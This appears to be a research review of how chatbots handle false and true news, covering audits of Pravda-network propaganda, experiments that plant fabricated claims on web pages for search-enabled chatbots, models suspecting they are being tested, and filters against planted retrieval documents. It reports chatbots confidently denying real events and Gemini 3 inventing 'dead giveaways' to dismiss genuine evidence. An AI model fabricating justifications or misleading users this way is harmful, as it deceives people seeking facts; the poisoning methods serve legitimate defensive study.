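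This pattern is good evidence that chatbots cite Pravda when they find little else. It is weaker evidence against "grooming", the theory that the network floods the web to influence chatbots, because a network that publishes millions of pages will have the only pages on many obscure subjects. Alyukov and colleagues reply that Pravda copies stories indiscriminately, whereas a deliberate effort to exploit voids would concentrate on neglected subjects. Their reply concerns the network's intentions, but a user who asks about those subjects gets the same sources either way. We also can't tell from links whether Pravda's articles affected a model through its training data.

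### Why the rates differ

A third test, NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), helps to explain the gap. NPR and NewsGuard asked six chatbots a neutral and a leading question about each of 15 false claims from Russia, China and Iran, but left out malign prompts. On average, the chatbots debunked the claims about three-quarters of the time.

| | NewsGuard | Alyukov and colleagues | NPR |
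|---|---|---|---|
| Date of publication or test | Published March 2025 | Tested April 2025 | Tested July 2026 |
| Chatbots | 10 | 4 | 6 |
| Answers | 450 | 416 | 180 |
| Questions | Neutral, leading and malign | Neutral | Neutral and leading |
| What counts as failure | Repeating the claim, even with a caveat | Confirming the claim | Anything short of a full debunk |
| Failure rate | 34% | 5% | About 25% |

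A third of NewsGuard's prompts were written as if by a user who wanted misinformation. A chatbot that complied may have recognized the claim as false but failed to refuse, rather than trusted a bad source. NewsGuard didn't publish separate rates for its three prompt styles, so these cases can't be separated out. But they don't explain all the failures. Six of the ten chatbots repeated the claim when NewsGuard asked "Why did Zelensky ban Truth Social?", and four said Azov fighters had burned an effigy of Trump when asked neutrally whether this had happened.

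Alyukov and colleagues reworded the first of these as "Did Zelensky ban Truth Social?" and told the chatbots to begin with yes or no. That wording invites the chatbots to check the claim. They also asked the question after NewsGuard had published its report, so a search could have returned the report's rebuttals, although the researchers didn't test for this.

The sample is smaller than it looks. Each chatbot answered the same 13 questions eight times, but for every chatbot except Gemini, the answers to a repeated question differed in only 3–4% of cases, so the repeats added little evidence.

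NewsGuard's own rates have also varied. *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) gives 18% for August 2024 and 35% for August 2025. Between those dates, chatbots gained web access and declined fewer questions, as Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) points out. Both changes made them more useful for some questions but exposed them to more false pages. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) puts the rate for January 2026 at just over 28%. Results also vary by language. In *AI Misinformation Monitor*, Sadeghi, Labbe and colleagues (2025) found that chatbots failed more than half the time in Russian and Chinese, counting non-answers as failures.

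### How chatbots handled the sources

In the NPR test, chatbots sometimes assessed their sources explicitly. Asked how many people had signed a petition against Taiwan's president, ChatGPT answered that the numbers seemed to come from Chinese state media and not from audited data. Meta AI did worse with a claim that thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed in France illegally after medical treatment. It attributed the claim to the French magazine *Le Point*, which had never published it. Pro-Russian sites had spread a video that impersonated the magazine, and Meta AI repeated the false attribution. It mentioned only in the sixth paragraph of its answer that it could find no official confirmation.

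NPR also compared the chatbots with ordinary search engines. For this comparison, it counted a chatbot's answer as a failure if the answer didn't challenge the false claim at all, and a page of search results as a failure if every relevant link repeated the claim. A page could therefore pass with one relevant link that didn't repeat the claim, even if a user wouldn't have clicked on it. Chatbots still failed less often than search engines. The AI summaries that search engines place above their results failed more often than the links.

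A chatbot may therefore repeat propaganda in a quarter of difficult cases and still be better than the search page it replaces. Google objected that many of the failed responses gave useful context and that such queries are rare.

### A disease that doesn't exist

Researchers at the University of Gothenburg invented an eye disease, bixonimania, and posted fake papers about it online. ChatGPT, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot then described it as real, according to the OECD's *AI Chatbots Spread False Medical Information After Experiment With Fabricated Disease* (2026).

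The papers contained unusually clear warnings. According to Mind Matters, they included thanks to a professor at "The Starfleet Academy", a funding credit to a foundation for "advanced trickery", and the statement that "this entire paper is made up". The disease's name was also a clue, because doctors use "-mania" for psychiatric conditions, not eye diseases. A reader who saw the admission should have given the papers no weight, but a chatbot's answer doesn't show whether the system had read the full paper or only a title and summary. Some human experts missed the clues too. *‘Bixonimania’ Is a Fake Disease* (Walker, 2026) reports that three researchers in India cited the papers in the medical journal *Cureus*, which later retracted their article.

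One success proves that a false claim can get from a web page into a chatbot's answer, but it is almost no evidence of how often this happens. If somebody picked one false claim at random, published it and saw a chatbot repeat it, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate would run from 2.5% to 100%. Even this interval assumes that people would have heard about the hoax if it had failed, and journalists have little reason to write about an invented disease that no chatbot mentions.

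In *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs*, Guerra, Jobe and colleagues (2026) measured how often planted claims appear in chatbots' answers. They invented 56 harmless claims, such as one that small aircraft at an air show are always red, and published a web page for each. They then asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar Pro about the claims in a neutral, excited or skeptical tone. The answers included the page's content or a link to it in 31% of cases. Skeptical questions reduced this rate only slightly, and the researchers found no large difference between the three systems.

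Answers used or cited the content in 29.6% of cases, and only 26.8% of those answers carried a warning. In about 22% of all cases, then, the answer passed on the content without one. The share of answers that endorsed the claim is probably lower, because an answer counts as a success even if it merely reports what the page says.

These claims also had almost no competition, because the researchers chose subjects on which a search had found little or nothing, and their questions contained the invented terms or details. Even a real term, if newly coined, would probably appear on only about one page. But the lack of other coverage is a reason to doubt a claim about red aircraft at a large air show, since thousands of visitors would have seen them. A success rate that combines both kinds of claim doesn't show whether the systems noticed the difference.

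### Questions about the day's news

All these tests were designed to find failures on false claims, so they don't measure how well chatbots use good sources. Suzgun, Shen and colleagues tested this in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026). Each day for two weeks in February 2026, they generated multiple-choice questions from that day's BBC reports in six languages (2,100 questions in all) and put them to six chatbots with web search.

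Gemini 3 Flash answered 95.6% of the questions correctly, Grok 4 95.0%, Gemini 3 Pro 93.7%, Claude 4.5 Sonnet 90.4%, GPT-5 85.0% and the older GPT-4o mini 69.0%. The answer options helped. On one later day, the researchers asked the questions both ways, and overall accuracy was 87% with options and about 70% without.

Few of the mistakes came from misreading a good source. Three language models sorted the 1,497 errors by cause, though all three agreed on only 54.5% of them. In 38.8% of errors, the search had found nothing adequate. In another 32.7%, it had found a different source on the same subject with different details. For example, a BBC Hindi article gave India's share of the world's merchant seafarers as 7%, while English-language sources gave 10–12%. The chatbots answered from the English sources and were marked wrong. Some of these answers may be reasonable choices between two respectable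 sources. These mismatches help explain why accuracy was only 79% in Hindi, compared with 89–91% in the other languages.

In 8.2% of errors, the chatbot found the evidence but overrode it with its own reasoning or prior beliefs. This happened in 123 of 12,600 answers, or about 1%, so outright disbelief of true news was rare here.

The chatbots did much worse when the question itself contained a mistake. The researchers altered one detail in each of 100 questions and added the option "Insufficient information to answer". One article reported the Center for Progressive Reform's estimate that the White House had started or completed 53% of the policies in a conservative plan. The altered question asked for the Heritage Foundation's estimate. A chatbot that ignored who had produced the estimate would choose 53%, which the test counts as wrong.

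| Chatbot | Flagged the false detail (%) | Answered correctly (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 59 | 70 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 80 | 55 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 78 | 46 |
| GPT-5 | 36 | 19 |

Claude 4.5 Sonnet flagged most of the false details but often still chose a wrong option. The multiple-choice format makes this result look worse than it would in conversation, where a chatbot could give the 53% figure and correct the attribution. The format is less of an excuse for GPT-5, which accepted the false detail 64% of the time. Suzgun and colleagues suggest that the chatbots take the user's version of events as fact and then look for material that fits it. If so, a leading question can plant a claim without any false document, and some of the failures in the NewsGuard and NPR tests may have come from the question rather than a Pravda page.

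### Live search engines but no real users

Tests of deployed chatbots include factors that a laboratory collection leaves out, such as commercial search rankings, company filters and rebuttals by other news outlets, and these seem to matter. In the tests by Alyukov and colleagues, only 4 of the 34 answers that linked to Pravda used the link to support the false claim, but in Zhang and Stadie's experiment, an invented article at the top of the results reversed most opposing forecasts. The comparison is loose, because asking whether a claim is true invites more scrutiny than asking for a forecast.

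The same realism makes it hard to find the cause of a failure. Users and auditors see the links a chatbot cites, not everything it read, so they usually can't tell whether the search missed a page or the model rejected it. Chatbots also differ in which sites they can use. Grok 4 cited the BBC in 28.5% of its answers and Claude 4.5 Sonnet never did, which Suzgun and colleagues attribute at least partly to the BBC's restrictions on automated access. A chatbot that cites a weaker source may not have had access to the better one. The systems also change during the research. After NPR told Microsoft about the failed queries, Bing stopped showing AI summaries for them.

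None of these studies observed ordinary users. Researchers or their software wrote every question, and they usually chose subjects where they expected trouble. The risk to a user depends on how often people ask such questions and how often chatbots fail on them. If one question in 10,000 concerned a planted claim and chatbots failed on a quarter of those, one answer in 40,000 would mislead. Alyukov and colleagues ask the companies to publish aggregate data on what people ask, which would replace the one in 10,000 assumed here with a measured figure.

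## Why do models sometimes disbelieve real events after their training cutoff?

Chatbots can also deny true news. The clearest cases involve events after the training cutoff, which nothing in the model's training can confirm. A denial alone doesn't show what went wrong. The system may never have searched, which leaves the model with no evidence to weigh. If it did search, or if the user pasted in a report, the model may have rejected good evidence as false. It may also have used the evidence while treating the situation as fiction or a test, in which case only its written reasoning shows the problem.

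### A denial without a search

Early on 3 January 2026, US forces captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro. A little before 9 a.m. Eastern time, the magazine *Wired* asked four chatbots why the United States had invaded Venezuela and captured Maduro. Slashdot's *The US Invaded Venezuela and Captured Nicolás Maduro* quotes two of the answers. ChatGPT replied "That didn't happen" and blamed the confusion on sensational headlines and misinformation on social media. Perplexity, a chatbot sold as a search tool, answered that no credible reporting supported the question's premise and that Maduro was still president "as of late 2025". Marcus's *Why ChatGPT can’t be trusted with breaking news* reports that Claude and Gemini did not make this mistake.

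The version of ChatGPT that *Wired* used had a training cutoff of September 2024. But the Tow Center for Digital Journalism argues in CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don't They?* (2026) that the cutoff can't be the whole explanation. ChatGPT searched the web and answered correctly when the center asked it the same question on 5 January. OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in two days, so the center blames inconsistent decisions about when to search. Searching takes time and computing power, so chatbots use automatic routers to select the questions that need it. The companies don't disclose how these routers work. A Perplexity spokesperson told *Wired* that its system had flagged the question as "likely fraud" and so devoted fewer resources to the answer.

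The retest doesn't prove that ChatGPT skipped the search on 3 January, because there was far more coverage to find by 5 January. Marcus also found the problem gone only a couple of hours after *Wired*'s test, and suspected that OpenAI had patched it. But the quoted answers support the Tow Center's explanation. Neither contains an objection to any particular report of the capture, which a model that had read and rejected the morning's news would probably have raised. Marcus attributes the error to the models themselves, which he thinks lack a stable picture of the world that they can revise. His explanation fits less well, since ChatGPT gave the right answer when it had search results to use.

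ChatGPT had no news of the capture because it didn't search, but that doesn't explain why it denied that the capture had happened. *Wired*'s question took the capture for granted. "Why did Zelensky ban Truth Social?" also takes an event for granted, but that event never happened, and most of the chatbots in NewsGuard's audit accepted its premise. A model that can't search has little basis for telling such questions apart, so it will repeat the false claim about Zelensky if it accepts every surprising premise and deny the capture if it rejects them all. When it can't check, it should say that it doesn't know. The models in Zhang and Stadie's forecasting study did this when asked about recent events without any documents.

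*Wired* called the denials expected behaviour for systems with a training cutoff. The Tow Center called them a product defect, because the companies advertise live search as the way round the cutoff and users can't see when it fails to start. It added that a confident denial may lead people who have heard true news to believe that somebody has manipulated them.

### Rejecting genuine evidence

In November 2025, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy tried Gemini 3 a day before its release and told it that the date was 17 November 2025. The model's training data ended in 2024, and it accused him of trying to trick it. *Gemini 3 refused to believe it was 2025 and hilarity ensued*, a TechCrunch report reprinted by BusinessGhana, says that Karpathy then supplied news articles, images and search results. Gemini 3 called them AI-generated fakes and listed "dead giveaways" in the images. Karpathy then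 noticed that the Google Search tool was off. Once it was on, the model confirmed the headlines, accepted the date and apologized.

The lack of a search contributed here too, but this time the model had evidence in its context and rejected it. Some caution was reasonable because all the material came through Karpathy, which made it weaker evidence than the same number of independent reports. Anyone who would fake one article to win the argument would probably fake the rest as well. The results of the model's own search are much harder for a user to forge, so it makes sense that they had more effect.

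Other parts of the exchange are harder to defend. Companies release models months after the training data end, and people keep using them long afterward, so a model in use is nearly always past its cutoff. Gemini 3 should therefore have treated a date later than its training data as likely, even before Karpathy offered any proof. The "dead giveaways" are worse, because the material was genuine. The model had produced evidence for the conclusion it started with, and that evidence might have convinced a user asking about something harder to check than the date.

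### Treating the present as an error or a fiction

*Gemini 2.5 is convinced it is 2024*, a user's post on Google's developer forum, describes a milder case from about April 2025. While working on a script with the user, the model wrote in its reasoning that some dates were "far in the future" and attributed this to the clock on the user's machine, not a fault in the script. When the user asked what day it was, the model apologized but still described 3 April 2025 as about a year away.

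Users of Gemini 3 Pro have reported that, even with search switched on, the model's reasoning treated real news from 2026 as satire or a simulated scenario. The model usually gave a reasonable answer anyway, so a test that scored only final answers would miss the mistake. The mistake still matters, because a model that treats news as hypothetical may mix its own predictions with reported facts.

### Summaries of 800 documents from 2026

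The most systematic evidence comes from Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* (June 2026). The researchers wrote 800 prompts requesting a summary of a document dated 2026. A second language model then checked the tested model's reasoning and answers, and the score was the share of responses that expressed any doubt that the year really was 2026.

The researchers looked for the cause in supervised fine-tuning, the stage of training in which a model learns from example prompts paired with responses. Another model, called the teacher, often writes those responses. The researchers trained several copies of Gemini 3 Flash from before this stage on the same 10,000 prompts, changing only the responses. The prompts came from the training data of Olmo 3, an open model that doesn't doubt the date. A copy trained on responses by Gemini 3.1 Pro doubted the date, while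 a copy trained on Olmo's original responses did not. Using Kimi K2.5 or GLM 5.1 as the teacher gave further evidence that the teacher matters. The doubt therefore came mainly from the responses, not from the prompts or earlier training.

When the researchers mixed Gemini's and Olmo's responses at random, date scepticism rose steadily as Gemini's share increased. They then selected 734 prompts for which either response mentioned a date. The table simplifies the results to yes or no, but they differ by degree.

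| Responses to the 734 date prompts | Responses to the other prompts | Does the trained model doubt the date? |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini's | Gemini's | Yes |
| Olmo's | Gemini's | No |
| None (prompts dropped) | Gemini's | Yes |
| Gemini's | Olmo's | Yes |
| Olmo's | Olmo's | No |

Removing the date prompts from the training data had almost no effect, but replacing Gemini's responses to them with Olmo's worked. Google DeepMind suggests that doubting the date is consistent with the rest of Gemini's responses, so a model trained on those responses doubts the date even without examples of it. Olmo's responses to the date prompts give the model a different example to follow. The researchers don't know whether the model infers a whole character from Gemini's responses or generalizes from milder doubts that the filter missed.

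Gemini 3.1 Pro, the teacher model, doubted the date more often than its student did. The experiment therefore traces the habit to the teacher but doesn't explain how the teacher acquired it.

All the test documents are dated 2026, so a developer who used this remedy would also need to check that the model still noticed false dates, such as 2062 on a forged letter.

Other models besides Gemini are affected. A reader who commented on the Google DeepMind post ran a quick test of three open models and found that Google's Gemma 3 and Gemma 4 showed date disbelief, but not much more than Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B.

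### The year a model assumes

A model may doubt a document's date because it has the wrong idea of the current year. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2026) tests which year models assume, both by asking them directly and by having them continue a phrase such as "In 1960 there". A model that continues with "was" is treating the year as past, while "is" or "will" treats it as present or future. The implied current year is the first one for which the present and future forms are more probable than the past forms.

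In fine-tuned models, both methods gave a year within one year of the training cutoff. A model used two years after its cutoff therefore starts from a date at least a year too early, unless something in its context corrects it.

Stating the year in the system prompt, the operator's instructions at the start of a conversation, corrects the year a model names far more than it corrects the model's verb tenses. The researchers tried every year from 1900 to 2250 on a small Olmo model that they had trained to expect such a statement. The model named the right year 94.6% of the time, but its verb tenses matched that year only 1.7% of the time. Two larger models, Qwen3.5-27B and Qwen3.5-9B, always named the right year, but their tenses matched it for 53.3% and 1.1% of the years, respectively. Editing the model's parameters could change either the named year or the tenses, but an edit that fixed one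 barely changed the other.

This split could explain how a model can give the year as 2026 and then reason as if 2025 lay ahead. However, Van Adrichem and colleagues didn't test whether the year implied by a model's tenses affects its trust in documents, and the Google DeepMind results suggest that this implied year isn't the main cause of date scepticism. The tense-based year comes from pre-training, the first and longest stage of training, and is hard to change with fine-tuning. When the researchers fine-tuned eight models on data with shifted years, the tenses matched the target year in only one. The stated year comes from fine-tuning, and adding 200 to every year in the data changed a model's answer from 2023 to 2223. Date scepticism also appeared or disappeared depending on the fine-tuning responses, so it behaves more like the stated year.

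### Not remembering an event

A model might also doubt an event because it has no memory of it. That is good evidence only if the event would have been in the training data. Suppose a model remembers 95% of major events from before its cutoff. For one of these, the likelihood ratio of having no memory is

P(no memory | event happened) / P(no memory | event did not happen) = 0.05 / 1 = 0.05

so the odds that it happened fall to a twentieth of what they were. For an event after the cutoff, the model would have no memory either way. The ratio is then 1, and the missing memory should change nothing. To use the right ratio, a model has to know both its cutoff and when the event is supposed to have happened.

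Models often get their own training cutoff wrong. *LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues, 2025) tested a large set of models on 1,713 questions about unpredictable news events from 2021 to 2025. It treated a sudden drop in accuracy as a sign that the training data had ended or thinned out, and compared the date of the drop with the cutoffs given by the company and by the model.

| Model | Company's cutoff | Model's own answer | Drops in accuracy |
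|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | October 2023 | October 2023 | October 2023 |
| Grok-4 | November 2024 | Late 2023 | November 2024, January 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | April 2024 | February 2023, December 2024 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | July 2024 | September 2021 | September 2023 |

GPT-OSS-120B gave a training cutoff two years before its accuracy dropped. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy dropped at two points 22 months apart, and it declined to answer 46.8% of the questions about events between them. Having no memory of an event from that period is weak evidence that it didn't happen, even though the period lies before the official cutoff.

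The models also handled questions beyond their knowledge differently. The prompt told them to write "I don't know" if they didn't know the answer. After its last drop in accuracy, Gemini 2.5 Flash declined 99% of questions, while GPT-OSS-120B declined only 32%.

Placing the cutoff too early leads a model to disbelieve real events when it also takes the cutoff for today's date. Otherwise, the early estimate should, if anything, make the model more open to news, because it would treat more of the past as outside its training. Google's image model Nano Banana seems to have made a similar mistake about the date. In a September 2025 post that van Adrichem and colleagues cite, Simon Willison reported that the model, when asked for key events of December 2024, placed that month in the future. Its documented cutoff was June 2025, so the events should have been in its training data.

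### How many reports should it take?

Even a model that knows the date and its cutoff has to decide whether to believe something very unlikely. Suppose it gives an event such as the capture of Maduro a prior probability of one in 10,000. Suppose also that each of several news organizations would certainly report the event if it had happened, and would report it falsely one time in a hundred, independently of the others. Each report then has a likelihood ratio of 100. After k reports,

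posterior odds ≈ 100^k / 10,000

One report raises the probability to about 1%, two raise it to 50%, and three raise it to 99%. A low prior is therefore a good reason to want a second and third source, but it can't justify disbelieving widespread independent coverage.

The possibility of a test changes this. Let t be the probability that somebody is testing the model with invented documents. In a test, all the reports will agree, however many there are. Let c be the chance that such a test would feature this particular event, and let p be the prior probability of the event. However many reports the model reads, the probability can't rise above

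(1 − t) × p / [(1 − t) × p + t × c]

The table shows the probability that the event is real when c is one in 1,000.

| Agreeing reports | No chance of a test | 1% chance of a test | 50% chance of a test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 2 | 50% | 48% | 8% |
| 3 | 99% | 90% | 9% |
| 10 | over 99.99% | 91% | 9% |

A model that assumes an even chance of being tested stays at 9% however much coverage it reads, because a test would contain the same coverage. Better evidence has to come from a source that a tester is unlikely to control. Live search may be one such source, which fits what happened when Karpathy turned on the search tool.

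The value of c matters as much as t. If a model concludes that it must be in a test because the news is so strange, it is in effect setting c to 1, as if every test featured the capture of Maduro. The limit then falls to about 1%, even if the model gives a conversation only a one-in-a-hundred chance of being a test. But a tester could have invented many other strange events, so even if strangeness in general points to a test, a detailed report of one particular event is much weaker evidence of one.

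*ClashEval* showed that models judge claims by their plausibility, but how often this makes them reject true news depends on the task. When Zhang and Stadie asked models directly whether passages were fabricated, the models often said that genuine ones were. The chatbots that Suzgun and colleagues tested on BBC reports seldom overrode the evidence they had found. Most BBC stories are far less surprising than the capture of a president, though, so chatbots may reject true but extraordinary news more often.

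### Do artificial training scenarios make models suspicious?

Developers train and test models on many invented scenarios, so a model could learn to expect them. In the example's terms, training would have given it a high t. This would naturally explain why models sometimes describe real news as a simulation in their reasoning, but the evidence for it is mixed.

Models encounter much of the invented material during reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards successful attempts at tasks. Google DeepMind's *SFT drives Gemini's safety properties* compared the released versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash with versions that had only gone through pre-training and supervised fine-tuning. Both sets scored much the same on a range of safety tests, including how often they recognized that they were in an evaluation, so the later stages added little to Gemini's suspicion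 of being tested. Reinforcement learning may still have contributed indirectly, because a teacher model that has been through it can pass on its habits when its responses are used for supervised fine-tuning.

The date experiments tested more directly whether talk of simulations causes date scepticism. For 2,327 of the 10,000 prompts, Gemini's or Olmo's response mentioned that the model might be in a simulation. If training on those responses had made models doubt the date, replacing them should have reduced the doubt sharply. The effect was no larger than Google DeepMind expected from the number of responses alone. Replacing the responses to the date prompts had a much larger effect, although there were fewer than a third as many. This is evidence against simulation talk as the cause, but it and date scepticism could still have a common origin in the teacher.

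Gemini models are sometimes suspicious for reasons unrelated to dates. Another commenter on the Google DeepMind post pointed to AI Village, a public experiment with AI agents, where Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote that it had "irrefutable proof of a hostile, intelligent adversary" manipulating its environment. A single case can't establish a general tendency, but it suggests that retraining a model on dates alone might not remove other forms of the same suspicion.

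A model that thinks it is probably being tested still has good reason to treat the news as real when it answers. If the test is only about summarizing a document, taking the document at face value does no harm, and if the user is real, denying the news misleads them. Taking the document at face value could be a mistake if the test is whether false documents can fool the model. Even then, looking for independent coverage is better than judging the story by how strange it seems, and a user with a real question would need the model to do the same.

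## Can prompts and filters remove bad evidence without losing good evidence?

Developers who can't retrain a model can still change its instructions and the documents it reads. Many of these changes make models rely less on bad evidence. Most of them also make models rely less on good evidence, so they have to be judged on both effects. In some models, some prompts reduce reliance on bad evidence more than on good evidence. The most thorough filter removes nearly every planted article, but also about a third of the genuine news.

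### Rating the source before answering

Ashkinaze and colleagues tried four other ways of asking for the second answer, after the model had seen a news site's figure:

- The step-by-step prompt asked the model to reason before answering.
- The reliability prompt asked for a rating of the site and told the model to move further for a more reliable one.
- The Bayesian prompt gave the same advice, but presented the task as updating a prior belief on new evidence.
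- The defence prompt asked whether the original answer had been right, and told the model to keep it if so.

Different prompts improved different measures. Step-by-step reasoning improved two measures of whether models move towards the truth. The reliability prompt raised source discernment only slightly, to 0.09. The Bayesian prompt also raised source discernment, but it lowered truth discernment because the models moved too far and abandoned more of their correct answers.

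The Bayesian prompt instructs the model to treat the site's reliability as the strength of the evidence, but not to consider how confident it was in its first answer. Suppose a model's errors on some subject are typically a third the size of the site's. The variance formula for combining two estimates would give the site's figure a weight of 1/(1 + 9), or 0.1. A model that followed the prompt's advice to "update significantly" for a reliable site would give it much more weight. The reliability prompt has the same omission, so this can't fully explain why the Bayesian prompt did worse. Calling the task an updating problem may itself suggest that the answer should change.

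The defence prompt improved correct defence, but a prompt that made a model keep every answer would do the same.

Ashkinaze and colleagues recommend adding instructions like these to deployed systems because they take so little effort to add. This seems sensible for the reliability prompt, though the gain is small. But the Bayesian prompt shows that an instruction can improve a model's use of sources and still make its answers worse.

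### A rule for using track records

Prompts had a much larger effect in the scenarios by Zhang and colleagues, where two observers disagree and the prompt gives each one's track record. For three Qwen models that hardly used the records, the researchers added material with no new evidence to the end of the prompt. The table shows how many percentage points the models' choices moved when the observers swapped track records and when the two reports swapped places in the text.

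| Added to the prompt | Qwen3.5-27B: track records | Qwen3.5-27B: text order | Qwen3.6-27B: track records | Qwen3.6-27B: text order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.0 | 41.8 | 4.6 | 26.7 |
| Irrelevant text of similar length | 0.2 | 16.0 | 0.8 | 11.7 |
| Relevant facts, restated in prose | 25.6 | 6.6 | 13.6 | 3.3 |
| The same facts, arranged by source | 25.2 | 2.1 | 17.8 | 2.2 |
| Arranged facts and a weighting rule | 64.4 | 1.7 | 65.0 | 1.4 |

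The weighting rule is a fixed statement of how evidence should count, and it gives no hint of the answer. Adding it to the restated facts raised the effect of track records by a further 39.2 points in one model and 47.2 in the other. Arranging the facts by source made little difference to how much the models used track records. The models could already identify the better observer almost every time, so they apparently lacked a reason to use that information.

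Adding irrelevant text more than halved the effect of text order but did not make the models use track records. This is a useful control because a researcher who compared only the first and last rows might credit the rule with an improvement that almost any added text would produce.

With the rule, all three models still chose correctly every time the scenario included a trusted record that settled the answer, whatever the researchers had added. This rules out a general refusal to believe evidence, although a decisive record is an easy case. The rule did weaken some good evidence in Qwen3.5-27B, where it reduced the effect of the time of an event by 11.8 points compared with the arranged facts alone, but that effect was still larger than with the original prompt (70.5 points compared with 52.0).

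The third model, Qwen3.5-9B, never moved by more than 0.6 points in response to track records. The rule made it respond more to whether two reports were independent, raising that effect from 36.2 to 58.2 points. But all four additions, including the irrelevant text, made it more sensitive to text order. A prompt tested on one model can therefore do harm in another, even within the same series.

The method also requires a record of how often each source was right. A company could keep such a record for its own analysts or suppliers, but a web search returns pages from thousands of sites that have none.

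### Telling a model which flaws to look for

A prompt can also direct a model to the evidence itself. Pradhan and Goley added three instructions to the workplace chats in which one analyst disagrees with three other sources. The first, a general instruction to evaluate all sources critically, had almost no effect on reliance on impossible statistics. The second was to verify that each source's statistics were consistent and flag any that weren't. The third was a checklist. The model was to check whether the precision fitted the sample size, whether any correlation exceeded known limits, and whether the method suited the study, and to give less weight to sources that failed.

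The checklist is meant as a best case, since whoever wrote it knew which kinds of flaw would appear. The table gives the analyst's influence as an SPI, which runs from 0, when the answer equals the other sources' average, to 1, when it equals the analyst's figure.

| Model | Impossible statistics: no instruction | Impossible: consistency | Impossible: checklist | Valid statistics: no instruction | Valid: consistency | Valid: checklist |
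|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.67 | 0.43 | 0.28 | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.50 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.64 | 0.49 | 0.19 | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.42 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.48 | 0.29 | 0.26 | 0.58 | 0.43 | 0.54 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.38 | 0.40 | 0.37 | 0.52 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.48 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 0.65 | 0.46 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.55 | 0.81 |

Pradhan and Goley conclude that even the checklist produces "blanket skepticism" and that no prompt made any model selective. The table partly supports them, because any sizeable fall in reliance on impossible statistics came with some fall for valid ones. But blanket scepticism should reduce both by about the same amount, and the reductions often differ greatly. With the checklist, GPT-5.4's reliance fell by 0.22 for impossible statistics and 0.04 for valid ones, while Claude Opus 4.5's fell by 0.39 for impossible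 statistics and 0.18 for valid ones.

The gap between how the models treated valid and impossible statistics widened in all six. In Claude Opus 4.5, it grew from almost nothing (0.01) to 0.22. "Partly selective" would describe these results more fairly than "blanket".

The consistency instruction gave Claude Opus 4.5 an even better balance, cutting its reliance on impossible statistics by 0.24 and on valid ones by 0.05. This is more encouraging than the checklist result because a company could use the instruction without knowing the flaw in advance. But the same instruction was less selective with GPT-5.4, cutting its reliance on impossible statistics by 0.19 and on valid ones by 0.15.

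If reliance on the bad evidence goes up, a wider gap doesn't count as selective discounting. In Qwen3-32B and OLMo, the checklist increased the analyst's influence even when the statistics were impossible. Perhaps these models applied the checks incorrectly, classified the analyst as passing, and gave the figure more weight as a result.

All these figures are averages over three scenarios, and the published table gives no margins of error for the changes, so a fall of 0.04 or 0.05 could be due to chance. The test material may also explain some of the lost trust in valid statistics. The valid interval in the retention chat, 72–78%, is nearly twice as wide as the simple formula gives for 2,400 customers. The analyst mentions a correction for multiple comparisons, which could account for the extra width, but a model told to check precision against sample size could still trust the analyst less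 because of it.

### Deleting suspicious passages

A filter removes bad documents before the model uses them, so the model doesn't have to discount them while it answers. Companies already sell filters for retrieved text, including Microsoft's Prompt Shields and NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails, but these mainly look for hidden instructions, sensitive data and irrelevant material. Zhang and Stadie adapted the approach to false news in their forecasting study. Their filter works as follows:

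1. The search returns five passages.
2. The forecasting model reads each passage alone, with the date, and answers whether it is fabricated.
3. The system deletes every passage that the model calls fabricated.
4. The same model makes a forecast from whatever is left.

In 5% of cases nothing was left, and the model had to forecast from the question alone.

The filter deleted 99.7% of the invented articles. When an invented article was at the top of the results, the filter reduced the share of opposing forecasts that reversed from 74% to 23%, not far above the chance rate of 17%. On a separate set of benchmark questions, an article that pointed the wrong way cut accuracy by 25 points without the filter, and the filter eliminated this loss.

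But the filter also deleted 34% of the genuine passages. When the researchers added a genuine news article that the system had not already found, the filter deleted it 47% of the time. With this filter, Gemini's tendency to treat real news as false affects every search.

### How common must planted documents be?

Whether that trade is worthwhile depends on how many documents are planted. Let q be the share of retrieved passages that are planted, and let L be the harm done by one planted passage, measured in units of the harm from losing one genuine passage. The filter catches nearly every planted passage and deletes about 34% of the genuine ones, so it does more good than harm when

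L > 0.34 × (1 − q) / q

In the experiment, one passage in five was planted. At that rate, the filter is worth using if letting a planted passage through does more than 1.4 times as much harm as removing a good one. That threshold rises to 34 times if one passage in a hundred is planted, and to about 340 times if one in a thousand is.

A planted article can easily do more harm than the loss of one genuine passage among five, because planted articles often reversed the forecast. L could be very large for a system that trades on its forecasts and whose operators expect it to be targeted. A ratio in the hundreds is much harder to defend for a general search tool, because planted pages are probably rare on most subjects.

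The same models were good at picking out the one invented passage among five, so a filter that always deleted the single most suspicious passage might catch most lone planted articles. When there was no attack, it would lose only one genuine passage in five. Zhang and Stadie didn't test this filter, and if there were two planted passages, it would leave one in place.

### Splitting the evidence into groups

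Partitioned retrieval limits the damage from false documents without trying to recognize them. Xiang and colleagues introduced the best-known version, RobustRAG, in 2024. It divides the evidence into groups, has the model answer separately from each group, and combines the answers. It can take the median for numbers and a vote for yes-or-no questions. For longer answers, it can keep only the keywords that enough of the answers share.

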